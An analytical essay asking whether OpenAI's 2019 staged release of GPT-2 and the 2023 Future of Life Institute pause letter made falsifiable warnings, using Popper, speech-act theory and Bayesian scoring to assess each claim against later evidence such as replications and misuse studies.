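# Were the withholding of GPT-2 and the 2023 AI pause letter falsifiable warnings?

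## The two calls, and what a warning must state before it can fail

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back the full version because people might misuse it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to hold off training more powerful systems for at least six months. Both were precautionary calls. OpenAI decided to hold back, and the letter demanded that laboratories do so, because harm was possible and before anyone knew whether it would occur. Critics now often call both false alarms. Whether the critics are right depends on what OpenAI and the letter's signatories claimed, and on whether anything could have shown those claims to be wrong.

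GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text and can write a page or more by adding that word and predicting again. Its predictions depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running text through the model and adjusting these numbers until the predictions improve. The learned numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it by training it further. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a training set of 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It could imagine people using the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing (messages that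 trick people into handing over passwords or money). It also wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. By May 2019 OpenAI had settled on staged release, which means publishing increasingly large versions of a model, with time between them to study the effects.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released the same month. The pause was to last at least six months and be public and verifiable. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua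 Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and of Elon Musk.

### Two senses of "false alarm"

People use "false alarm" to mean either a failed forecast, where the predicted event did not happen, or an unjustified precaution, which was not worth its drawbacks given what people knew at the time.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a hurricane will hit a coastal town on Tuesday, the mayor orders an evacuation, and the storm turns out to sea. The forecast was wrong, but the evacuation may still have been sensible if the forecaster's evidence was good and the storm could have killed hundreds of people. If the forecaster had instead given the storm a one-in-five chance of hitting the town, the miss would not have shown the forecast to be false. Residents might still complain, perhaps rightly, that one in five was too low to justify evacuating, but they would have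 to weigh the burden of leaving against the danger of staying, because the miss alone would not settle the question. A forecast can also be right and the precaution wrong, as when a forecaster correctly predicts drizzle and the mayor evacuates the town.

So establishing one complaint does not establish the other. A critic who says that a forecast failed also needs to find a forecast, which can be hard in documents written mainly to explain a decision or to argue for one.

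### What a warning needs before it can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. A falsifiable claim may still be true, since the observation need only be possible. Popper's model was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that light from distant stars would bend by a definite amount as it passed the sun. Arthur Eddington measured the bending in 1919. Popper thought psychoanalysis could not be tested this way. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save a child. The psychoanalyst can explain either act by the same kind of hidden desire, repressed in one man and sublimated in the other, so neither act could count against the theory.

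Popper also wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", with agreement on which observations would count as a refutation. Otherwise both sides can choose their criteria after seeing the result.

An undated warning cannot meet this standard because nobody can prove it false, a problem Popper noticed in bare claims of existence. Nobody can show that "unicorns exist" is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because failing to find a unicorn in one place leaves all the other places. Similarly, one election could prove that "AI-written propaganda will swing an election some day" is true, but no number of years without one can prove it false, because it could still happen later. A deadline makes such a claim falsifiable. Finding a man of 151 would disprove "Every man dies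 before the age of 150" but not "Every man dies."

Here is an invented warning about GPT-2 that could have failed: "If OpenAI publishes the full model's weights, then within nine months criminals using it will have stolen at least a million dollars, in the judgement of three security researchers whom both sides accept." It specifies an event, a level of severity, a deadline, a condition and who decides whether the warning came true.

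- Without the event ("GPT-2 will do harm"), two people can look back on the same nine months and disagree about whether the warning came true.
- Without the million dollars, one successful prank fulfils the warning. Alternatively a critic dismisses every real case as too small.
- Without the deadline, the warning has the unicorn's form.
- Without the condition, the warner takes the blame for a quiet period in which no criminal had the model.
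- Without the three researchers, the sides have no agreed way to establish what happened.

Popper took that last item seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every test ends when people decide to accept a plain statement about what happened at a particular place and time. He compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach under rules that existed before the trial. The court then treats the verdict as fact, though a higher court may quash it. Agreeing on such rules beforehand matters more for misuse of a text generator than for most things, because a fraudulent message doesn't show what wrote it and the victim has little reason to wonder. When OpenAI decided to publish a larger version in May 2019, the factors it listed included both evidence of use "in the wild" and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe. Nine months without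 a known case could therefore have included misuse that nobody detected.

If the deadline passes without the predicted harm, the warner may offer an explanation. Popper allowed such explanations only if they made a new prediction that could fail. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 observers found Neptune, which saved Newton's theory. Popper thought that Marxists had failed to make a new prediction of this kind. The first communist revolutions came in relatively undeveloped economies, where Marx's theory had not led anyone to expect them, and its defenders blamed circumstances without saying what to expect next. A warner who says in month ten that the fraud happened but went unnoticed makes his claim untestable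 unless he adds a new prediction, such as that a search of a certain spam archive will turn up text from GPT-2.

Popper held that unfalsifiable claims can still be meaningful and useful, and that people sometimes find a way to test them later, as astronomers did with Copernicus's idea that the Earth goes round the sun. An undated warning may be true and may deserve action. But a year without the predicted harm does not refute it, and going unrefuted does not count in its favor.

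### What counts against each kind of sentence

Few real warnings are as complete as the invented one. People who issue warnings assert, speculate, ask and demand, which philosophers of language call speech acts. The evidence that would count against a warning depends on which of these acts the person is performing.

The flat assertion is the simplest case. "Criminals will use GPT-2 to steal a million dollars by December" is false if December ends without the theft. Searle and Vanderveken's *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (1985) defines predicting as asserting something about the future while presupposing that one has evidence for it, so a critic can also challenge the prediction before the deadline by asking for that evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "How do you know?" is a proper reply to an assertion but not to a conjecture, because someone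 who conjectures doesn't claim to know.

A December without fraud would count against a warning that criminals "will" use GPT-2 for fraud by then, but not against a warning that they "could," because something can be possible without happening. Evidence that criminals can't use the model this way would count against the "could" warning. If skilled testers spent weeks trying to get a passable phishing message out of GPT-2 and failed, the warning would be in serious doubt. A "could" warning therefore often contains a testable claim about what the model can do, and researchers can test it in a laboratory on the first day. It doesn't include an estimate of how many people will use that capability, so a reader who takes "could" to mean "probably will" is adding a likelihood that isn't in the warning.

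A stated probability sits between these. Neither outcome would contradict the forecast "There is a 10% chance that criminals will steal a million dollars by December." Only forecasts of 0% and 100% can fail outright on a single case. But the outcome can still make 10% look better or worse than another probability, and we can calculate by how much.

Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a conditional bet from a bet on a conditional, which helps in judging a warning whose condition is never met. In their example of a conditional bet, a speaker bets five dollars that the Republicans will win, but only if the Democrats nominate Carter. If the Democrats nominate someone else, nobody wins or loses. A bet on a conditional is a bet that a whole if-then statement is true, and it is in force from the start. Suppose someone warns that "if OpenAI releases the full model, fraud will follow", and OpenAI never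 releases it. In elementary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a warner who had bet on the whole statement would win simply because OpenAI withheld the model, and nobody would agree to pay. It seems fairer to treat the warning as a conditional bet and call it off. The absence of fraud would then neither support nor refute the warning.

The letter's signatories also asked questions, such as "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* classes questions with requests and orders, because a person who asks one is trying to get the hearer to say something. The hearer can answer a question or decline to, but can't refute it. In asking this one, the signatories assumed that machines can produce such a flood and that people might allow it, and those assumptions could be false.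 But they gave no size or date for the flood, so a critic who wants to test these assumptions has to supply both.

### Why a demand is neither true nor false

The central sentence of the pause letter is a demand. To show how a demand relates to the facts, Searle borrows a story from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes to the supermarket with a list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon, bread. A detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the cart. At the door the two lists are identical, but then both men discover that the cart contains pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops". The husband can't correct his that way, because he would still have the wrong meat.

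Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has to match the world, and any mismatch is an error in the list, whereas the husband has to make the world match his list. Assertions and predictions work like the detective's list, while requests, orders and demands work like the husband's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point by saying that an assertion succeeds if it is true and a command succeeds if the hearer complies.

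A lab that kept training larger models after March 2023 did not meet the pause letter's demand, but this did not show the demand to be false. Six months without a disaster would not have shown that either. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights in 2019 was likewise an act, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false.

People who make demands do take on commitments, though. Much of Searle and Vanderveken's theory concerns what else a speaker is committed to by performing a given speech act. Someone who warns you that you are in danger is committed to the claim that you are in danger. Urging a course of action presupposes that there are reasons for it, and recommending it presupposes that it is good in general, not only for the hearer. They define "demand" more narrowly, as telling someone forcefully to do something without leaving the option of refusal, so a robber can demand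 a wallet without believing that handing it over is good for the public.

Unlike the robber, the letter's signatories gave reasons, and those reasons concerned everyone's interests, so they were urging and recommending as well as demanding. A six-month pause has drawbacks, including at least delayed research and products. Anyone who recommends one as good in general must think the risk justifies those drawbacks. Searle observes that a speaker cannot acceptably say "I state that p but do not believe that p." "Pause for six months, although the danger does not justify it" sounds wrong in much the same way.

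A critic can dispute the pause letter even where it contains no forecast, by showing that one of its stated grounds is false or that the pause would have sacrificed more than the risk warranted. But whether a risk justifies a precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much would be lost by waiting, so a person can believe the precaution is justified while thinking that the harm will probably not happen.

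### Three forecasts and nine quiet months

When someone gives a probability of harm and no harm follows, how much does that count against them? Suppose OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 at once, and three people had put the chance of serious misuse within nine months at 90%, 10% and 1%. Suppose also that they had agreed on what "serious" meant and who would decide, and that no serious misuse occurred in those nine months.

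The standard tool here is Bayes' rule, which tells an onlooker to shift belief towards whichever view had given the actual outcome the higher probability. The 90% view left a 10% chance of quiet. The 1% view left a 99% chance. If the onlooker began with even odds between those two, belief in the 90% view is now

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. That comes close to a refutation. For the 10% view, which had left a 90% chance of quiet, the sum against the 1% view is

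0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

Belief has fallen from 50% to about 48%. The person who said 10% has lost little credibility, because that person also expected the nine months to be quiet.

Forecasters often use another measure, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

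| Stated chance of serious misuse | Belief after nine quiet months, starting from even odds against the 1% view | Brier score if quiet | Brier score if misuse occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 9% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 10% | about 48% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% | (the comparison view) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If no serious misuse occurs, the 1% forecaster scores best, the 10% forecaster is close behind, and the 90% forecaster is far off. That one result doesn't show that 1% was the right forecast. Suppose there are a hundred separate cases like this, and serious misuse occurs in ten of them. Forecasting 10% each time gives a total score of 9.0, and forecasting 1% each time gives about 9.8. Lower is better, so the 10% forecaster wins over the whole series despite scoring worse in the ninety cases without serious misuse.

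One instance of serious misuse is also much stronger evidence than one period without any. If the 10% and 1% views started at even odds, a single instance would have raised the probability of the 10% view to about 91%. Lowering it to 9% would take about twenty-four independent periods like the first, all without serious misuse. Anyone who warns of an unlikely harm will therefore usually look slightly wrong, and only a long record can show whether the warnings were any good.

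Neither OpenAI nor the signatories of the letter put a probability on their warnings. OpenAI's list of imaginable misuses could be read as a 90% forecast or a 10% one, and a period without such misuses would be strong evidence against the first but almost none against the second.

### When people heed the warning

The arithmetic above assumed that OpenAI released the model. If OpenAI had instead withheld it for the nine months, and this had removed the danger entirely, all three people would have been certain of quiet, and the quiet would not have changed the odds. A partial precaution weakens the test but doesn't eliminate it. If withholding the model halved the danger, the three figures would become 45%, 5% and 0.5%, and nine quiet months would lower the probability of the 90% view to about 36%, compared with 9% before.

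| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning ignored** | The hazard was real, and very low estimates of it lose ground. Whether the precaution would have prevented the harm is still open. | This is the cleanest test. It counts heavily against a confident forecast, slightly against a low probability, and not at all against "could". |
| **Warning heeded** | The hazard was real, and the precaution was too weak, came too late or guarded the wrong route. | Either the precaution worked or there was nothing to prevent. The outcome alone cannot separate the two. |

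Forecasts are tested fairly in the top row, but even there, a harm that occurs does not prove the warner right about everything. If thieves strike a house whose owner ignored advice to buy a particular lock, the adviser was right about thieves but may have been wrong about the lock. If the owner follows the advice and thieves still break in, people can learn something about the lock too, provided they can trace how the thieves got in.

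In the bottom right-hand cell, a sound precaution and a needless one produce the same uneventful record, and the better the precaution works, the less evidence remains that anyone needed it. To tell the two apart, people have to look outside the cell, either at a similar system that somebody else released without the precaution or at what happens after the precaution ends. OpenAI's decision allowed for both checks. OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that some researchers could reproduce and publish its results, and it said withholding would limit how many groups could do so at first and allow more time for discussion. It also planned to publish larger versions over time under staged release.

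If little harm follows a delayed release, that is good evidence about the delayed release but weaker evidence about what would have happened if everyone had been given the full model in February 2019. The delay gave the public time to hear about the model and researchers time to study how to detect its output, which was the stated purpose of the staged release.

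## What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2, and which parts could be checked

OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019 mostly describes what GPT-2 could do and gives scores on standard language tests that other researchers could try to match. The passages on danger and on the decision to withhold the model are shorter and much more cautiously worded. The table lists the main sentences from those passages and what became of each.

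| OpenAI's words | Kind of sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We can also imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes": misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing | A "could" warning, with no likelihood, size or date | Researchers got GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda and convincing fake letters to a government agency. By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". |
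| "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" | A report of OpenAI's own doubt, false only if insincere | OpenAI's staff expressed the same doubt in public afterwards. |
| "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results" | An assertion about the present | True. More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August 2019. |
| Withholding "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" | A belief about the decision's effect, which a quick public copy would have refuted | No full-size public copy appeared for about six months. |
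| Withholding "gives the AI community more time to have a discussion" | The same kind of belief, but vaguer | A discussion took place, though much of it was about publicity. |
| Concerns of this kind, "which we expect may grow over time" | A hedged forecast with no date | OpenAI also restricted access to its next model, GPT-3. No date was set by which the forecast could fail. |
| "We will further publicly discuss this strategy in six months" | A promise, which OpenAI could keep or break | OpenAI kept it in August 2019. |

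### How much OpenAI said it knew

It seems fair to read OpenAI's list of misuses as a claim about GPT-2's ability, which testers could check, because OpenAI published samples next to the list and described how good the model was. Saying that it could "imagine" these misuses would not alone have committed OpenAI to much, since people can imagine impossible things. OpenAI found that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical subjects. It also explained that further training on Amazon reviews would let a user generate reviews with a chosen star rating.

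According to many headlines, OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported a clarification that OpenAI had not meant to give journalists the impression that it knew the model was dangerous. It was unsure whether GPT-2 was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general than about this one. A long period without apparent harm after release would be evidence against the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, but not against the claim that OpenAI did not know whether it was safe, because that claim is about the evidence OpenAI had in February 2019.

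On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jack Clark, then its policy director, compared the model to a lawn mower that sometimes drips a little oil on the grass. He said in 80,000 Hours' podcast on *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* that most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak, and that OpenAI wanted to see what would happen if it did. His colleague Miles Brundage said in the same interview that OpenAI had explained its decision openly to start a debate and establish a norm. In June Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI had been "somewhat uncertain as to the threat" and had chosen caution. According to the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), OpenAI also did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh the threat against the model's usefulness to scientists.

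Nobody can ever be sure that a new model is safe, so "we were not sure" could justify withholding any model for any length of time. To answer this objection, OpenAI needed to say what evidence would be enough for release. It did not do so in February, but by August it had a partial answer, described below.

Clark came closest to a dated forecast in an interview with MIT Technology Review for *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). He gave the technology "one or two years" to mature, after which it "could be used for disinformation or propaganda". If text generators had still been producing mostly gibberish in February 2021, he would have been wrong about how fast they would mature. But he set no date for a propaganda campaign and did not say that one would happen.

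In February 2019, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, predicted harm more firmly than OpenAI did. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, noted that OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the danger. He himself wrote, "I'm sure it will be used maliciously". He expected a powerful tool for disinformation at massive scale, and thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government trying to sway an election. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. He argued that publishing it would bring the abuse sooner, while withholding it would leave the people affected with fewer defenses and less understanding. Like OpenAI, he set no deadline for his prediction.

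### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes. It later relabelled the three smaller ones, so the same model can appear under two names in accounts of the period. In the names, M stands for million parameters and B for billion.

| 2019 | Model released | First label | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M | Published the technical paper |
| May | 355M | 345M | Began sharing the two larger models privately with research partners |
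| August | 774M | 762M | Reported on the first six months |
| November | 1.5B (also written 1558M) | 1.5B | Published the code and a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

In May OpenAI judged that the 355M model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest model but a substantially lower risk than the full one. It also thought that many others could already train a model as capable as the 355M one, so withholding it would have achieved little.

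OpenAI came closest to stating a test in its August update. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change the plan. The public therefore knew in advance what kind of evidence would favor further delay. But OpenAI did not say how much misuse would be enough, so it could have justified either release or delay after almost any finding.

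### Did withholding the model buy time?

OpenAI believed it could limit and delay copying of GPT-2, and this was its most testable claim about the decision to withhold the model. The day after the announcement, Howard provided a benchmark by estimating that another organization would need at least a couple of months and about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 after trial and error.

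By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. The company Hugging Face had adopted its own staged release, as had researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI with GROVER, a similar system for writing news. A student in Munich also worked on a full-size copy that summer but decided not to publish it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the student complained that the tools were so poorly documented that he could only get them to work by trial and error.

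A full-size copy appeared later in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how two master's students at Brown University, with no earlier experience of language modeling, had built it by adapting GROVER's code. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they collected their own in the same way, by following links that Reddit users had voted up. The copy performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried, and they published its weights.

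The Brown team argued that their success in reproducing GPT-2 undermined the case for withholding it. They wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that if two beginners could do it, many other interested parties could too. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tools for spotting machine-written text.

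They were right about how easy the model was to copy. But OpenAI had claimed only to limit who copied it at first, and that claim held up, since the first public full-size copy took about six months, longer than Howard's minimum. The difficulty of the work explains only part of the delay. Several groups had the means to publish a copy and chose not to, at least some of them after hearing OpenAI's argument. Such voluntary restraint can end whenever one group disagrees, as it did in August. Staged release can also fail faster. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The price of copying also kept falling, and by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train from scratch, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later*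 (2024).

It is harder to say whether the AI community used the time for discussion. In early March the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI where guests acted as an imaginary company's review panel and considered whether to publish a piece of research. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley wrote in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research* that GPT-2 had inspired the event. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* that the post "certainly succeeded at prompting discussion". Policy specialists mostly welcomed the post, but many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for attention and objected that closed models are harder to verify.

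The Next Web was harsher. It blamed OpenAI for sending journalists a message that mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing models in general, and it thought the resulting argument was about media hype instead of how to detect fake text. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI predicted more time for a discussion and a discussion took place, but OpenAI had not said what would make it useful.

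### What the partners' tests found

Several of the misuses on OpenAI's list depend on readers believing the text. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest. They explained in the American Political Science Association's *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* that they wanted to know whether such text could pass as authentic, which comes before whether it can persuade anyone. In one group of readers, 72% judged the machine-written articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. To imitate how a disinformation team would probably work, a person had picked some of the better samples for these readers, so the 72% reflects a human and a model working together.

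Cornell then compared the three largest models. The study used 200 respondents per model and a single news prompt, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release. Readers gave text from the 355M model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, text from the 774M model 6.72, and text from the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

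OpenAI said in November that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It was reasonable to ask how much the full model would add, because the public already had the 774M model. But judging each step only against the one before can make a large total increase look small. The score rose 0.65 points from the 355M model to the 774M model and another 0.19 to the full model, which put the full model 0.84 points above the one released in May. The survey also used only one news story, so it can't show how the models compare at impersonation or phishing.

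The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a center for research on terrorism and extremism, tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. Its researchers further trained versions of the model on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The adapted models could generate propaganda for each. This is good evidence for OpenAI's warning that the model could be misused, at least for propaganda. The test did not show whether any extremist group wanted such a tool, and members of these groups can write propaganda themselves.

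OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI thought this rate was too low for the detector to be used alone, and had suggested in August that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 messages come from a machine, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It flags 95 of the 100 machine messages, but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of the 590 flagged messages are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to about 91%. OpenAI's research also suggested that detectors became less accurate when GPT-2 was trained further, as the Middlebury researchers had done and a serious abuser probably would. So in 2019 nobody could scan the internet and count the texts that GPT-2 had written.

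### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI mostly looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring potential abusers. Solaiman and colleagues divided them into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. The researchers monitored online forums, where people in the lower two tiers often discuss their plans. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, largely from people who did not seem to understand the technology well, but no direct misuse.

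OpenAI reported in November that it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and that determined people could build a similar model without its help.

This method would detect a hobbyist who boasted on a forum or a criminal who shared tools there, but it would miss a spammer who worked alone and kept quiet, and very probably a state agency. The finding is therefore decent evidence that GPT-2 had not become a popular tool among amateurs, but weak evidence about skilled abusers, who were best able to do harm.

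### A thousand comments to Medicaid

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an experiment from the last week of October 2019 that shows how much text written by GPT-2 could go unnoticed. Weiss sent GPT-2's comments to a US federal agency that was taking public comments online about Idaho's request to change its program under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Federal agencies must invite public comments on many proposed rules and consider the relevant ones.

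Max Weiss used the smallest GPT-2 model (124M parameters), which OpenAI had released in February. He trained it further on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations in 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 distinct comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop submitted all 1,001 between 26 and 30 October, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. After 897 submissions the website began to block his computer's address, so he sent the rest through other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. He estimated that such an operation would cost under $100.

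Weiss then asked people on a paid survey site to label 20 comments each as human or machine, after screening out anyone who could not spot obviously bad machine text. The 108 people who passed got 49.63% right, about the same as chance. They correctly identified the machine's comments only 31% of the time. They were not trained investigators and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, though a busy official might not spend much longer.

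Weiss had put hidden tags in his comments. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them. No harm followed. But a lobbying group could have done the same that week without disclosing it, and OpenAI would not have found out by searching the forums. In *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier used the experiment to argue that governments were unprepared for automated campaigns. He also noted that OpenAI was restricting access to GPT-3. The restriction fits the 2019 expectation that concerns would grow, although a company can also restrict access for commercial reasons.

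The experiment also raises a problem for staged release. OpenAI used model size as a guide to risk, which was reasonable for long articles because larger models stay coherent for longer. But Weiss needed only short comments on one subject. The smallest model was good enough for that once he had trained it and thrown out the bad half of its output, so withholding the full model would not have stopped him.

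On the other hand, people did not need GPT-2 to flood a public consultation with fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. By one analysis that Weiss cited, 96% of them came from programs that swapped synonyms in and out of stock sentences. Researchers could later recognize those comments by their repeated phrases, which is harder with GPT-2's, but the older method had been good enough for whoever used it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had told MIT Technology Review in February, "You don't need AI to create fake news". If he was right, people may have passed over GPT-2 because simpler methods already worked.

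### What the full release tested

OpenAI said that people could misuse GPT-2, which the Middlebury and Medicaid experiments support, and that it did not know whether release was safe. It did not claim that full release would soon cause serious harm. If it had, the record would count heavily against it, because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019 and nobody has traced a large harm to it. As far as anyone can tell, Howard's prediction of disinformation at massive scale has not come true, but it had no deadline, so it has not strictly failed.

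The November release was a weak test even of the stronger claim. The Brown copy had been public since August, and OpenAI noted that others had released still larger language models since then. OpenAI went ahead partly to give the field an example of a completed staged release. The quiet that followed therefore shows what happened when OpenAI added one more large model to those already available. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened after a full release in February, when the public had nothing comparable.

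Poor detection weakens the evidence further. If people would notice only half of all cases of serious misuse, the earlier arithmetic changes as if the danger had been halved. Nine months with no known case would then leave belief in the 90% forecast at about 36% instead of 9%.

OpenAI did report one failed expectation. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the threat from low-skilled abusers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". Some people at OpenAI had evidently expected amateurs to take up the model faster, and they changed their minds after seeing little activity on the forums. OpenAI never published the earlier estimate as a number with a date, so outsiders can't tell whether it was slightly too high or far too high.

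## What the pause letter claimed, and which parts could be checked

OpenAI's 2019 announcement concerned its own model and its own decision. In its March 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked other organizations to change what they were doing, so more of the text consists of demands and reasons for them. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). The other signatories first saw the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it.

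| The letter's words | Kind of sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "immediately pause for at least 6 months", in a "public and verifiable" way | Demand | No lab announced such a pause. |
| If labs do not pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" | Demand with a condition | The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. |
| Four questions beginning "Should we" | Questions that assume the harms are possible | Readers can answer them but can't refute them. |
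| Develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" | Standard of conduct, neither true nor false | Labs kept developing AI without adopting it. |
| AI systems "can pose profound risks" | A "could" warning, with no likelihood or date | The Institute cited twelve works in support. Quiet months don't count against it. |
| Systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Assertion about the present, loosely worded | True of many written exams in 2023, disputed for other work. |
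| Labs are in an "out-of-control race" | Assertion mixed with a judgement | Company leaders confirmed the race. "Out of control" had no agreed meaning. |
| "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems | Sweeping assertion that one exception would refute | Too sweeping as worded, but a narrower version had good support. |
| GPT-5 is already in training (early version of the letter only) | Assertion about the present | OpenAI denied it, and the Institute removed it. |
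| "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause" | Flat forecast with no date or measure | No quiet period can refute it. |

### What a pause would have covered

Some people read the letter as a call to stop all AI development. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley described it as a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a witness who had signed the letter, corrected him. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Marcus said the signatories wanted to hold back only systems like GPT-5 and had asked for more research on safe and trustworthy AI. The Institute had already written in its FAQ that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and would not affect products already on the market.

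It is less clear which training runs the pause would have stopped, because "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify a measure of power. The Institute suggested using training compute as a proxy, with the pause applying above some threshold. But it gave no threshold, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether another lab's model was covered, although the Institute wanted them to be able to verify the pause.

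Computation might also have been the wrong thing to limit. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that developers would make models better "in other ways", as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also complained that the letter "totally left out" the safety problems of things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

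The Institute's standard for developing AI was just as hard to apply. Developers had to be confident that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable, and the bigger the possible effects, the more confident they had to be. The Institute didn't specify how confident, or who would decide. It also asked for safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent. Those principles require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a weaker standard because a car can meet it even though some drivers will die in crashes.

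The Institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" labs might need independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had named no date. The Institute did, but its date was for starting to take precautions rather than for any harm.

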